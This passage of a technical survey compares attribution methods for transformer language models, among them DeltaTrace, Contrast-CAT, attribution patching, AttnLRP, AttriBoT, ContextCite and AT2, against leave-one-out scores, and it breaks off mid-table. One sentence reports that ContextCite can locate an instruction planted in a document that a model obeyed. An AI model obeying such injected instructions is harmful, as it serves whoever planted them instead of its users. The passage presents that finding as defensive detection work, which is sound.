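The original rules cover functions of one input and weighted sums with fixed weights. Attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both change between the two runs, so the rules don't cover it.

Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 in the reference run, and a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in the actual run. Its contribution to the head's output rises from 0.2 to 2.0, an increase of 1.8. The change in value alone accounts for 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the change in weight alone accounts for 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The remaining 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 is an interaction that exists only because both changed. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the actual input doesn't divide the increase correctly, since it gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the value and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for the weight, which add up to 2.7 instead of 1.8.

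*Not Just a Black Box* had already proposed a rule for products in 2016, which gives half of the interaction to each factor, so the value gets 1.05 and the weight 0.75. But a transformer also needs rules for the softmax and the normalization. The early applications also offered little evidence that their attributions were faithful. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019), in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, ran DeepLIFT on a BERT model that answers questions about a passage, and had to rewrite the backward pass to handle attention. Their maps showed high scores moving from separators and punctuation in the early layers to likely answer words in the later ones. They judged these maps by eye and did not test them by removing tokens.

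*Order in the Court* (2021) compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and other methods on 500 texts from each of several datasets, using padding as the reference where a method required one. The average rank correlation between methods was 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.43 for a recurrent network. An analyst who switched methods on the transformer would often get a very different explanation, though this doesn't show which method was wrong.

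### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, extend the approach to current language models. Their method explains the log-probability of a fixed response and works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on the original prompt and records the response's log-probability, F₁.
2. It replaces all the tokens to be explained with end-of-sequence tokens, keeps the response fixed and records the new value, F₀.
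3. It goes backwards through the network with slopes calculated from both runs.
4. It multiplies each token's slopes by the difference between its embedding and that of the end-of-sequence token. The resulting scores add up to F₁ − F₀.

Each slope is the slope of a secant line, which joins the points on a curve at the reference and actual values, rather than a derivative, which is the slope of the tangent at one point. For a function of one input, this is the same as the Rescale rule, so the minimum network would still get scores of 0 and 2.

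For attention, with P for the weights, V for the values and a bar for the average of the two runs, the equal split becomes

Δ(PV) = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄

The same rule divides changes in the match scores between queries and keys. The softmax needs a rule of its own, because raising one token's match score lowers every other token's weight. If a token's weight goes from p₀ to p₁, DeltaTrace calculates the logarithmic mean

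ℓ = (p₁ − p₀) / (log p₁ − log p₀)

For weights of 0.2 and 0.5, this is about 0.33. If mᵢ is the slope that arrives at token i's attention weight, the slope for its match score is ℓᵢ(mᵢ − m̄), where m̄ is the ℓ-weighted average of the incoming slopes. Subtracting the average accounts for competition between tokens. The ordinary derivative of the softmax has the same form, with the actual weights in place of ℓ.

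Methods such as Value Zeroing keep the attention weights fixed. DeltaTrace recomputes everything in its second run, so it includes changes in these weights and the indirect influence that builds up across layers. But that run replaces the removed tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, which still receive attention. A prompt full of these tokens is also unusual, so some of the difference that DeltaTrace divides may come from the replacement.

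### Results and cost of DeltaTrace

Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), was usually the strongest competitor. It scores whole spans of a response together and traces their sources back through the model's reasoning. Liang and colleagues also compared their method with AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, and with a perturbation method that measures the effect of each mask separately, as leave-one-out does.

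The main test replaced the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a selection of tasks, where lower is better:

| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.095 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.239 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
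| Find 8 values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Questions that combine facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest area on 10 of the 13 tasks. The exceptions were the three tasks that ask for several keys, and with eight keys even AttnLRP did better. FlashTrace also had a lower area than DeltaTrace on all three with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the weakness is probably not specific to one model.

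On the same three tasks, however, DeltaTrace found more of the sentences that contained the answers. With two keys, its top 10% of tokens included 67% of this evidence, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. With eight keys, the figures were 14% and 8%. The deletion results matter more for leave-one-out, because a sentence can contain an answer without being the text whose removal most lowers the probability of the full response.

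The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace unusually well because its reference is the same input as the last step of the test, a prompt in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the tokens under study. A method that divides the effect of this replacement among the tokens has an advantage over one that measures the effect of each mask separately, so the perturbation method's poor results don't show that it measured single removals badly. If DeltaTrace had closely reproduced the perturbation scores, its deletion curves would have been similar, but the areas under them are much lower on most tasks. This suggests that DeltaTrace ranks tokens by something other than their separate effects, which may be more useful for finding the evidence behind a long response.

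DeltaTrace needs little time and memory for a method that runs the model twice. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and peaked at 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace processes attention in small blocks, so the extra memory grows linearly with the text's length, though the attention arithmetic still grows quadratically. Exact leave-one-out on a 1,000-token prompt would take 1,001 runs.

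### Real texts as references

Contrast-CAT avoids artificial references by using real texts that the classifier assigns to another class. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, designed it to remove features that a hidden state contains regardless of the predicted class. To explain why BERT calls "It is very slow." negative, for example, the method compares the sentence's hidden states with those of "It is a whole lot of fun" and other positive reviews. For token i, the score is

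scoreᵢ = Σₗ aᵢₗ gᵢₗ · (Aᵢₗ − Rᵢₗ)

Aᵢₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, and Rᵢₗ is the hidden state at the same position in the reference text. The vector gᵢₗ is the gradient of the class score, and aᵢₗ is the average attention to the token. The method uses 30 references per class, all from training texts for which the model gives that class a probability below 0.001.

Unlike DeepLIFT, Contrast-CAT uses ordinary gradients and adds up scores from every layer, so its scores don't sum to an output difference. It also matches words by position. In the example, it compares "slow" with "whole" because each is the fourth word of its review.

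On film-review sentences, Contrast-CAT reached an AOPC-based score of 0.654, where higher is better, and the best competing method reached 0.463. Contrast-CAT's score fell to 0.433 with references drawn at random from all classes, and to 0.089 with references from the same class. This supports contrasting classes, but much of the advantage over other methods comes from how Contrast-CAT filters its attribution maps. It makes one map per reference, tests each map by removing its top tokens, and averages only the maps for which this causes unusually large drops in probability. It therefore selects its explanations with nearly the same test that Han and colleagues use to evaluate them.

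In the paper's own breakdown, a version with one reference and neither attention nor the filter averaged 0.456 over four datasets. Using several references raised the average to 0.506, adding attention raised it to 0.556, and adding the filter raised it to 0.696. Without the filter, the method would have been only slightly ahead of its closest competitor, TIS, which averaged 0.534. The filter also requires extra model runs for each map, so on a short text it could take more computation than calculating the leave-one-out scores directly.

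### Exact sums with different shares

Many different sets of scores add up to the same total change, so an exact sum doesn't prove that the scores are right. For example, if a, b and c are all 0 in the reference input and 1 in the actual input, their product abc changes by 1. Splitting that change equally gives each factor ⅓. Treating the product as (ab)c and applying the two-factor rule twice gives ¼ to a, ¼ to b and ½ to c, while treating it as a(bc) gives ½ to a and ¼ each to b and c. Leave-one-out gives each factor 1 under any grouping, because it uses only the inputs and the output.

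VMamba, the image classifier that Kakati and Puhan studied, contains products of three factors. It replaces attention with a memory that it updates as it scans the image. On 1,000 images, grouping the factors differently hardly changed the maps. Assigning each interaction to whichever factor changed last had a larger effect, lowering the rank correlation with the equal split to about 0.83 or 0.85. Using the reference run's memory coefficients instead of the average of the two runs lowered it to 0.54. The contributions added up exactly in every case.

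The sum check can miss programming errors. Kakati and Puhan deliberately inserted a wrong derivative for inputs that equal their reference values. The sum stayed correct because those inputs contribute zero whatever their multiplier is. They detected the error only by comparing the multipliers with ordinary gradients, using a reference very close to the input.

They also tested whether the shares predicted the effects of setting individual parts of the network back to their reference values. The rank correlation between a part's share and the resulting drop in the logit never exceeded 0.39, and for some parts it was negative. The network's memory accounted for 30% of the logit difference with random-noise references, but blocking it raised the logit by 29% of that difference instead of lowering it. These interventions changed internal components rather than input patches, so the figures don't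 directly apply to tokens. When the reference was almost identical to the input, shares and effects agreed to within about 0.1%. With useful references, which were much further from the input, interactions between the parts made the shares poor predictors.

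## Gradients and relevance propagation as estimates of leave-one-out

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as its input changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every token. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about three forward passes, however long the text is. DeltaTrace takes a similar amount of computation, but it divides up the effect of replacing all the tokens at once. A gradient can estimate the effect of replacing each token alone, which is what leave-one-out measures.

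### The first-order estimate

Let e be a token's embedding, m the embedding of the mask token, and g the gradient of the output with respect to e. If the output changed in a straight line between the two embeddings, the token's score would be

score ≈ (e − m) · g

This is the first term of a Taylor series for the exact score. With d = e − m, the series begins

f(x) − f(x with a mask at i) = d·g − ½ dᵀHd + …

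where H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The second term corrects for the change in slope along the way.

Setting m to zero turns the formula into Gradient × Input, which therefore estimates the effect of replacing the token's embedding with zero. Neither version estimates the effect of deleting the token, because a text cannot change continuously from n tokens to n − 1. The gradient with respect to the attention mask estimates the effect of blocking attention to the token, but in a single head this estimate is only 1 − a times the actual effect, where a is the token's attention weight.

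The estimate can be too low or too high. In the earlier saturation example, removing a token lowered the margin by 2. When the margin starts at 6, the gradient of the probability predicts a drop of 0.005, but the true drop is 0.016. When the margin starts at 1, the predicted drop is 0.39 and the true drop is 0.46. Taking the gradient of the margin and then converting the result to a probability avoids this part of the error.

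Products cause the opposite error. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a query and a key both depend on the same input, x = 3. The query is 4x = 12 and the key is 5x = 15, so their product, the match score, is 180. Setting x to zero removes all 180, but the first-order estimate is 360. The estimate adds the effect of changing the query while the key stays at 15 to the effect of changing the key while the query stays at 12, and each effect is 180. In this example, adding the second-order term of −180 gives the correct value.

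### A test on proteins

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, compared the estimate with exact occlusion. Their model is a masked language model whose tokens are amino acids, with a layer that predicts properties of the protein, such as its electric charge. To raise or lower a property, they masked the 5% of amino acids that contributed most in the wrong direction and let the model fill the gaps. They tried several ways of choosing these amino acids on 50 proteins and 14 properties:

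| Method of choosing | Average change in the intended direction |
|---|---|
| Occlusion with the mask token | 0.0459 |
| Gradient × (input − mask) | 0.0435 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.0313 |
| Random choice | 0.0218 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.0187 |

The first-order estimate came within about 5% of occlusion, was about 100 times as fast, and kept 90% of occlusion's advantage over random choice. Gradient × Input uses the same gradient but kept only 39%, so using the mask embedding as the reference made a large difference. Gradient magnitude did worse than chance, probably because it has no sign and so doesn't separate amino acids that raise a property from those that lower it.

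The conditions were favourable because the model had only 24 million parameters and had learned to process mask tokens. Ismail and colleagues had also added random noise to the embeddings during training to make attributions more reliable, which may have made the output change more smoothly between embeddings. The test measured how useful the chosen amino acids were, not how closely the two sets of scores agreed.

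### Attribution patching and its errors

The same first-order step works for activations inside a network. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures the change in the output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these separate experiments with an estimate:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation in the run that receives the patch, a′ is its value in the other run, and M is the output of interest. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this takes 30,000 times less compute than patching every attention head at every position.

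Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 Small with pairs of prompts. One prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the other swaps the giver, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The estimates were good for the outputs of most layers and heads but poor for the first feed-forward block and for the residual stream, the running hidden state to which each layer adds. Nanda attributes the poor estimates partly to normalization, which makes the effect of a patch depend on its size relative to the rest of the hidden state. Also, the first feed-forward block works much like a second table of embeddings, with a separate entry for each token, so there is little reason to expect the model's output to change linearly between entries.

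The estimate may also be poor for token attribution. Replacing a token's embedding changes most of the hidden state at its position before the first layer, which makes it more like the patches where the estimate was poor than those where it was good.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. When attention is saturated, the gradient can be close to zero even though a large change in the match scores would redirect attention. In other cases, a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide its importance.

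Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. Across these combinations, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Adding the second-order term usually reduced the error. For the task with names in GPT-2, it reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But in Pythia-410M, a single-step correction overshot and raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%.

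A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term suggests that an estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the cases in which the error exceeded half the true effect, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. This check doesn't save computation for token attribution, because it takes one forward and two backward passes for each token, whereas the exact leave-one-out score takes one forward pass.

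Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error came from curvature in the network downstream of the patch, not in the patched component itself. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. So dividing every head's gradient by 1 − a would correct the estimated effect on that head's output, but probably not on the prediction.

### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a path instead of measuring it only at the actual input. With a reference input x′, the score of coordinate i is

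IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by taking the gradient at several points, so the computation required grows with the number of points but not with the number of tokens. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

As with DeepLIFT, a reference that replaced only one token would give that token's exact leave-one-out score, but using a separate path for each token would take more computation than leave-one-out itself. Analysts normally use one path for all the tokens together, which divides their joint effect among them.

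Integrated Gradients is also implementation-invariant, which means two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several proofs that only this method satisfies certain sets of axioms. However, each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, and none of the axioms requires the scores to match the effect of removing one token from an otherwise complete text.

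### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. The amount that a neuron receives is its relevance. The central principle is conservation, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the output f(x). For a layer that computes weighted sums, the usual choice is the epsilon rule:

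Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

zⱼ is the sum that reaches neuron j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum.

In a linear network, an input's relevance equals its exact leave-one-out score if removal means setting the input to zero. Suppose the output is 3x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The output is 1, and the relevances are 3 and −2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 2. A constant added to the output would keep its own share of the relevance without changing the relevances of x₁ and x₂, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

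Relevance propagation needs additional rules for transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that Gradient × Input loses nearly all the relevance at a normalization layer. Doubling a hidden state hardly changes its normalized version, so the gradient along the hidden state's own direction is almost zero. They solved this by holding the normalization's standard deviation constant during the backward pass. They also held the attention weights constant, so relevance reaches a token only through its value vector. Running ordinary Gradient × Input with these quantities held constant implements the method, which You et al. call CP-LRP.

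AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights. Where the weights multiply the values, it gives half the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' half through the softmax to the match scores and splits it equally between queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than competing methods on several language models and vision transformers.

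The earlier three-token head, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 2, 0 and −1, illustrates the difference. Its output is 0.8. CP-LRP assigns 1.0, 0 and −0.2 to the tokens, the same effects that Value Zeroing measures in a single head. AttnLRP assigns half of each amount to the value and half to the weight. Its softmax rule is then

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σₖ R(aₖ)]

where zᵢ is now a match score and aᵢ an attention weight. The brackets contain 0.30, −0.12 and −0.18, which are half the gradients for removing each token, with the opposite sign. So far the rule has the right form, but it then multiplies each number by the match score.

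This last step is hard to interpret as removal. Match scores of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 produce these attention weights. Adding 2 to every score leaves the weights and the head's output unchanged, but it changes the relevance of the first score from −0.21 to 0.39.

Holding the attention weights constant also works well for internal activations. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation, keeping the attention weights constant. On 100 pairs of prompts about givers and receivers, this raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. The improvements were smaller for attention outputs, and all the prompts came from three templates.

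*Revisiting LRP* (2025) instead criticizes existing transformer versions of LRP for ignoring the position vectors and so violating conservation. This matters for leave-one-out mainly when the removal operation shifts the remaining tokens, as deletion does.

### When the order of multiplication matters

You et al. show that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a network groups the factors of a product, a weakness it shares with the equal split of products in activation-difference methods. Their example is the product x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets 12 and the other two share the remaining 12.

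| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AttnLRP rule, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP rule, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Only the AttnLRP scores depend on the grouping. Gradient × Input matches leave-one-out here because the function is linear in each input when the other two are fixed. Integrated Gradients instead divides the 24 among the inputs.

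You et al. then trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits and computed its matrix products in both orders. The weights and predictions were identical, but the correlation between the two sets of AttnLRP scores was 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients is implementation-invariant and gave identical scores for both orders, but it estimated leave-one-out poorly, with a correlation of −0.37.

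### The comparison on BERT

In their main experiment, You and colleagues (October 2025) used BERT-base classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST (short sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). They computed leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time with the attention mask and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. The table gives each method's average correlation with these scores and its deletion gap, which is the average distance between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves.

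| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP was clearly the best estimate on short sentences, but its correlation of 0.52 with the leave-one-out scores accounts for only 27% of their variance. On full reviews, neither version of relevance propagation accounted for more than 7%. You et al. suggest that this is because longer texts contain more correlated tokens. They also rescaled each text's scores to sum to one, which could have affected the figures because it would reverse the signs wherever the original total was negative.

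To find out where the softmax rule causes errors, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in some layers and not others:

| Layers using the CP-LRP rule | SST, correlation | IMDB, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, most of the improvement came from the later half of the network, and layer 10 alone raised the correlation to 0.32. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. They offer two explanations. First, a softmax over equal match scores still outputs positive weights, which can attract relevance even when the inputs contain no evidence. Second, the rule relies on the slope at the actual input, which poorly estimates the effect of removing a token completely.

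The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching the first seven to nine layers raised the correlation to 0.30. Switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20 but improved the deletion gap, which widened from 6.36 to 6.67.

### Why other methods can beat leave-one-out

Both versions of relevance propagation did better than leave-one-out, the quantity they estimate. Their deletion gap was slightly wider on SST and twice as wide on IMDB. The reason is that every step of a deletion curve after the first tests the removal of a group, while leave-one-out measures only single removals.

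Suppose a review's logit is 3 if it contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, plus 1 if it contains "charming". With all three words, the logit is 4. Leave-one-out gives 0 to each of the duplicates and 1 to "charming". Another method might share the credit for the duplicates, giving 1.5 to each and 1 to "charming". Removing the words in order then produces these logits:

| Ranking | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first | Gap between the averages |
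|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 3, 0 | 4, 1, 0 | −0.33 |
| Shared credit | 4, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.33 |

Leave-one-out has the worse gap even though all its scores are exactly right. Removing "charming" does have the largest effect of any single removal, but a ranking scores better on the deletion curve if it places both duplicates early.

Full reviews probably repeat more evidence than single sentences do, which would help explain the larger difference on IMDB. The IMDB curves were also computed by removing tokens in chunks of 16 to save computation, while the correlations used single tokens, which made the two tests even less alike.

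The same conflict occurs with GIM, which Edin and colleagues designed to estimate the effect of removing several components together. When nearly all of a head's attention goes to duplicate tokens, the gradients for their match scores are close to zero. GIM flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that these tokens receive credit. It scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than other gradient methods on several language models. But when Zhang and Wang tested it on single components, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

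### Which yardstick should count

Agreement with leave-one-out is the right test of a method when the goal is to estimate what would happen if one word were missing. The deletion curve is more useful when the goal is to find a set of words that together support the prediction. A method that beats leave-one-out on the deletion curve may be useful for that second goal, but its scores aren't necessarily good estimates of the effect of removing a single word.

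A third option is to compare the scores with words that ought to matter. Arras and colleagues did this with about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They explained the difference between the logits for the singular and plural forms and checked how highly each method ranked the subject. The score is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so 1 means that the subject always came first:

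| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit, which extends ALTI by splitting the logit among the tokens, did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between model families. On BERT, AttnLRP beat the version with constant attention weights, but it ranked below that version in You and colleagues' correlations on SST. The two evaluations use different tasks and measure different things. A subject can rank first without its score matching the effect of its removal, and a model may also rely on other words that reveal whether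 the verb should be singular or plural.

This kind of test also depends on correct annotations. According to Arras and colleagues, an earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark with GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.81 on theirs.

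## Estimating many removals with few model runs

Gradients and relevance propagation need no removals, but they often estimate leave-one-out scores poorly. Researchers who work with long inputs to generative models mostly still use removals, and either reduce the computation each one takes or infer many effects from a few. The input is usually a question with a context of documents, and the units removed are sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens. The score is the drop in the log-probability of a fixed response that the model has already written. Exact scores can still take orders of magnitude more computation than writing the response.

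### Cheaper removals with AttriBoT

AttriBoT, developed by Liu and colleagues, combines several shortcuts. The simplest reuses the key-value cache from the run on the full prompt. Removing the 40th of 100 sentences leaves the keys and values of the first 39 unchanged, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Over all the sentences, this saves about half of the arithmetic. The measured speedup was about 1.6 times, and the scores differed from the exact ones only by rounding error.

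The next shortcut scores large blocks before small ones. Suppose the context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, and AttriBoT is set to keep two paragraphs. It removes each paragraph in turn, joins the two with the highest scores into a short context, and then removes their twenty sentences one at a time. This takes 30 removals instead of 100, and 20 of them use a context a fifth as long.

This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the correlation between the two was 0.97. A few large scores probably account for much of that correlation, since most sentences hardly affect the response. However, if two paragraphs state the same fact, both can score near zero and be dropped in the first round. If only one of them is kept, the sentence stating that fact will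 score higher in the shortened context than in the full one, because the copy is gone.

AttriBoT can also score the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 3.1 70B, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard sentences, then scores the rest with the large one. When Liu and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences, these included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores from the large model.

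For 100 sentences of equal length, their formulas give these savings:

| Shortcut | Reduction in arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Reuse cached keys and values | 2 times |
| Score ten paragraphs, then the sentences of the best two | 7.7 times |
| Replace the 70B model with the 8B model | 8.8 times |
| Score all sentences with the 8B model, then the best ten with the 70B model | 8.1 times |

Together, the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by using a statistical test to find outliers among the exact scores, then checking how highly each method ranked them. On three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT was more accurate for the compute it used than attention weights, gradient norms or sentence-embedding similarity. This measure covers only the few most important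 sources, so it is weak evidence about small or negative scores.

### Fitting a model to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. It removes a random set of sentences, leaving out each one with a probability of one half, and records the log-odds of the response.
2. It repeats this for, say, 32 random sets.
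3. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in this model is its attribution score.

A linear model of this kind is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the language model. One example, about the weather in Antarctica, had 98 sentences and used 32 runs. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, which suits responses that depend on only a few sentences. In this example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model was accurate.

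With unlimited runs and no LASSO penalty, a weight would equal the sentence's average effect over all combinations of the other sentences, not its leave-one-out score. A typical combination lacks half of the other sentences, while a leave-one-out score is measured with all of them present. In the earlier example with "superb" and "brilliant", adding either word alone raises the log-odds by 4.39, and adding it when the other is already there raises them by 0.25. Each word would get a weight of 2.32, the average of the two, but its leave-one-out score is 0.25.

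Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by removing the top one, three or five sentences, and by predicting the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat exact leave-one-out, attention and gradient norms on three datasets. As with relevance propagation, any advantage over leave-one-out must come from removing groups. Liu and colleagues instead measured agreement with leave-one-out, and found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite with orders of magnitude less compute.

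ContextCite can help find malicious text in a prompt. When a model obeyed an instruction planted in a document, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score of any source more than 95% of the time.

The random sets can be drawn with unequal probabilities. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each new set based on earlier results, using an algorithm that balances testing promising passages against exploring uncertain ones. Their method used up to 30% fewer model queries than existing methods, and its attributions were at least as good.

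### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs new removals for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move that cost into a single training stage. Their method, AT2, relies on differences between attention heads. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 put high attention weights on the three distances in the match report, while two other heads focused on apparently unrelated words. AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a source s by

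score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the head's total attention to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 random removals in each, for about 64,000 model runs. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the log-odds of the response. Scoring a new response then required no removals and took less than half as long as one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite uses 32 runs per response, so the training takes about as many runs as applying ContextCite to 2,000 responses.

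AT2 was about as accurate as a separate linear model fitted to each response using many removals. It beat gradient norms and a plain average over all heads, which did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, tracing its answers back to sentences in its intermediate reasoning.

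These results are surprisingly good for a method that ignores value vectors. Training can favour heads whose attention correlates with the effects of removal. But AT2 learns from texts with about half of their sources missing, so its scores, like ContextCite's, reflect a source's average effect across such texts more than the effect of removing that source alone.

### A sketch with a guarantee

None of these methods has a proven bound on its error. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues proved such a bound for an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores using a number of model runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

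The algorithm uses the continuous attention mask described earlier, which fades each token i by a level wᵢ between 0 and 1. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the fixed response at these levels. The full prompt gives φ(0). Removing only token i gives φ(eᵢ), where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A Taylor series connects the two:

φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + T⁽¹⁾ᵢ + T⁽²⁾ᵢᵢ + T⁽³⁾ᵢᵢᵢ + …

T⁽¹⁾ is the gradient, which one backward pass computes for all tokens. T⁽²⁾ is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, T⁽³⁾ has one for every triple, and so on. Leave-one-out requires only the entries whose indices are all the same.

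In the earlier three-token attention head, removing the first token, which has half of the attention, changes the output by −1.20. The terms of the series are −0.60, −0.30, −0.15, −0.075 and so on, so the first four cover 94% of the effect. Each term equals the previous one multiplied by the token's attention weight, so for a token with 90% of the attention, the first four terms would cover only 34%.

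Calculating the second-degree entries separately for each token would defeat the purpose, so the algorithm estimates them all together with random projections. Suppose T⁽²⁾ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the algorithm needs the diagonal entries, 2 and 3. It goes as follows:

| Random vector | Table times vector | Result times vector, entry by entry |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
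| (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, 2) |

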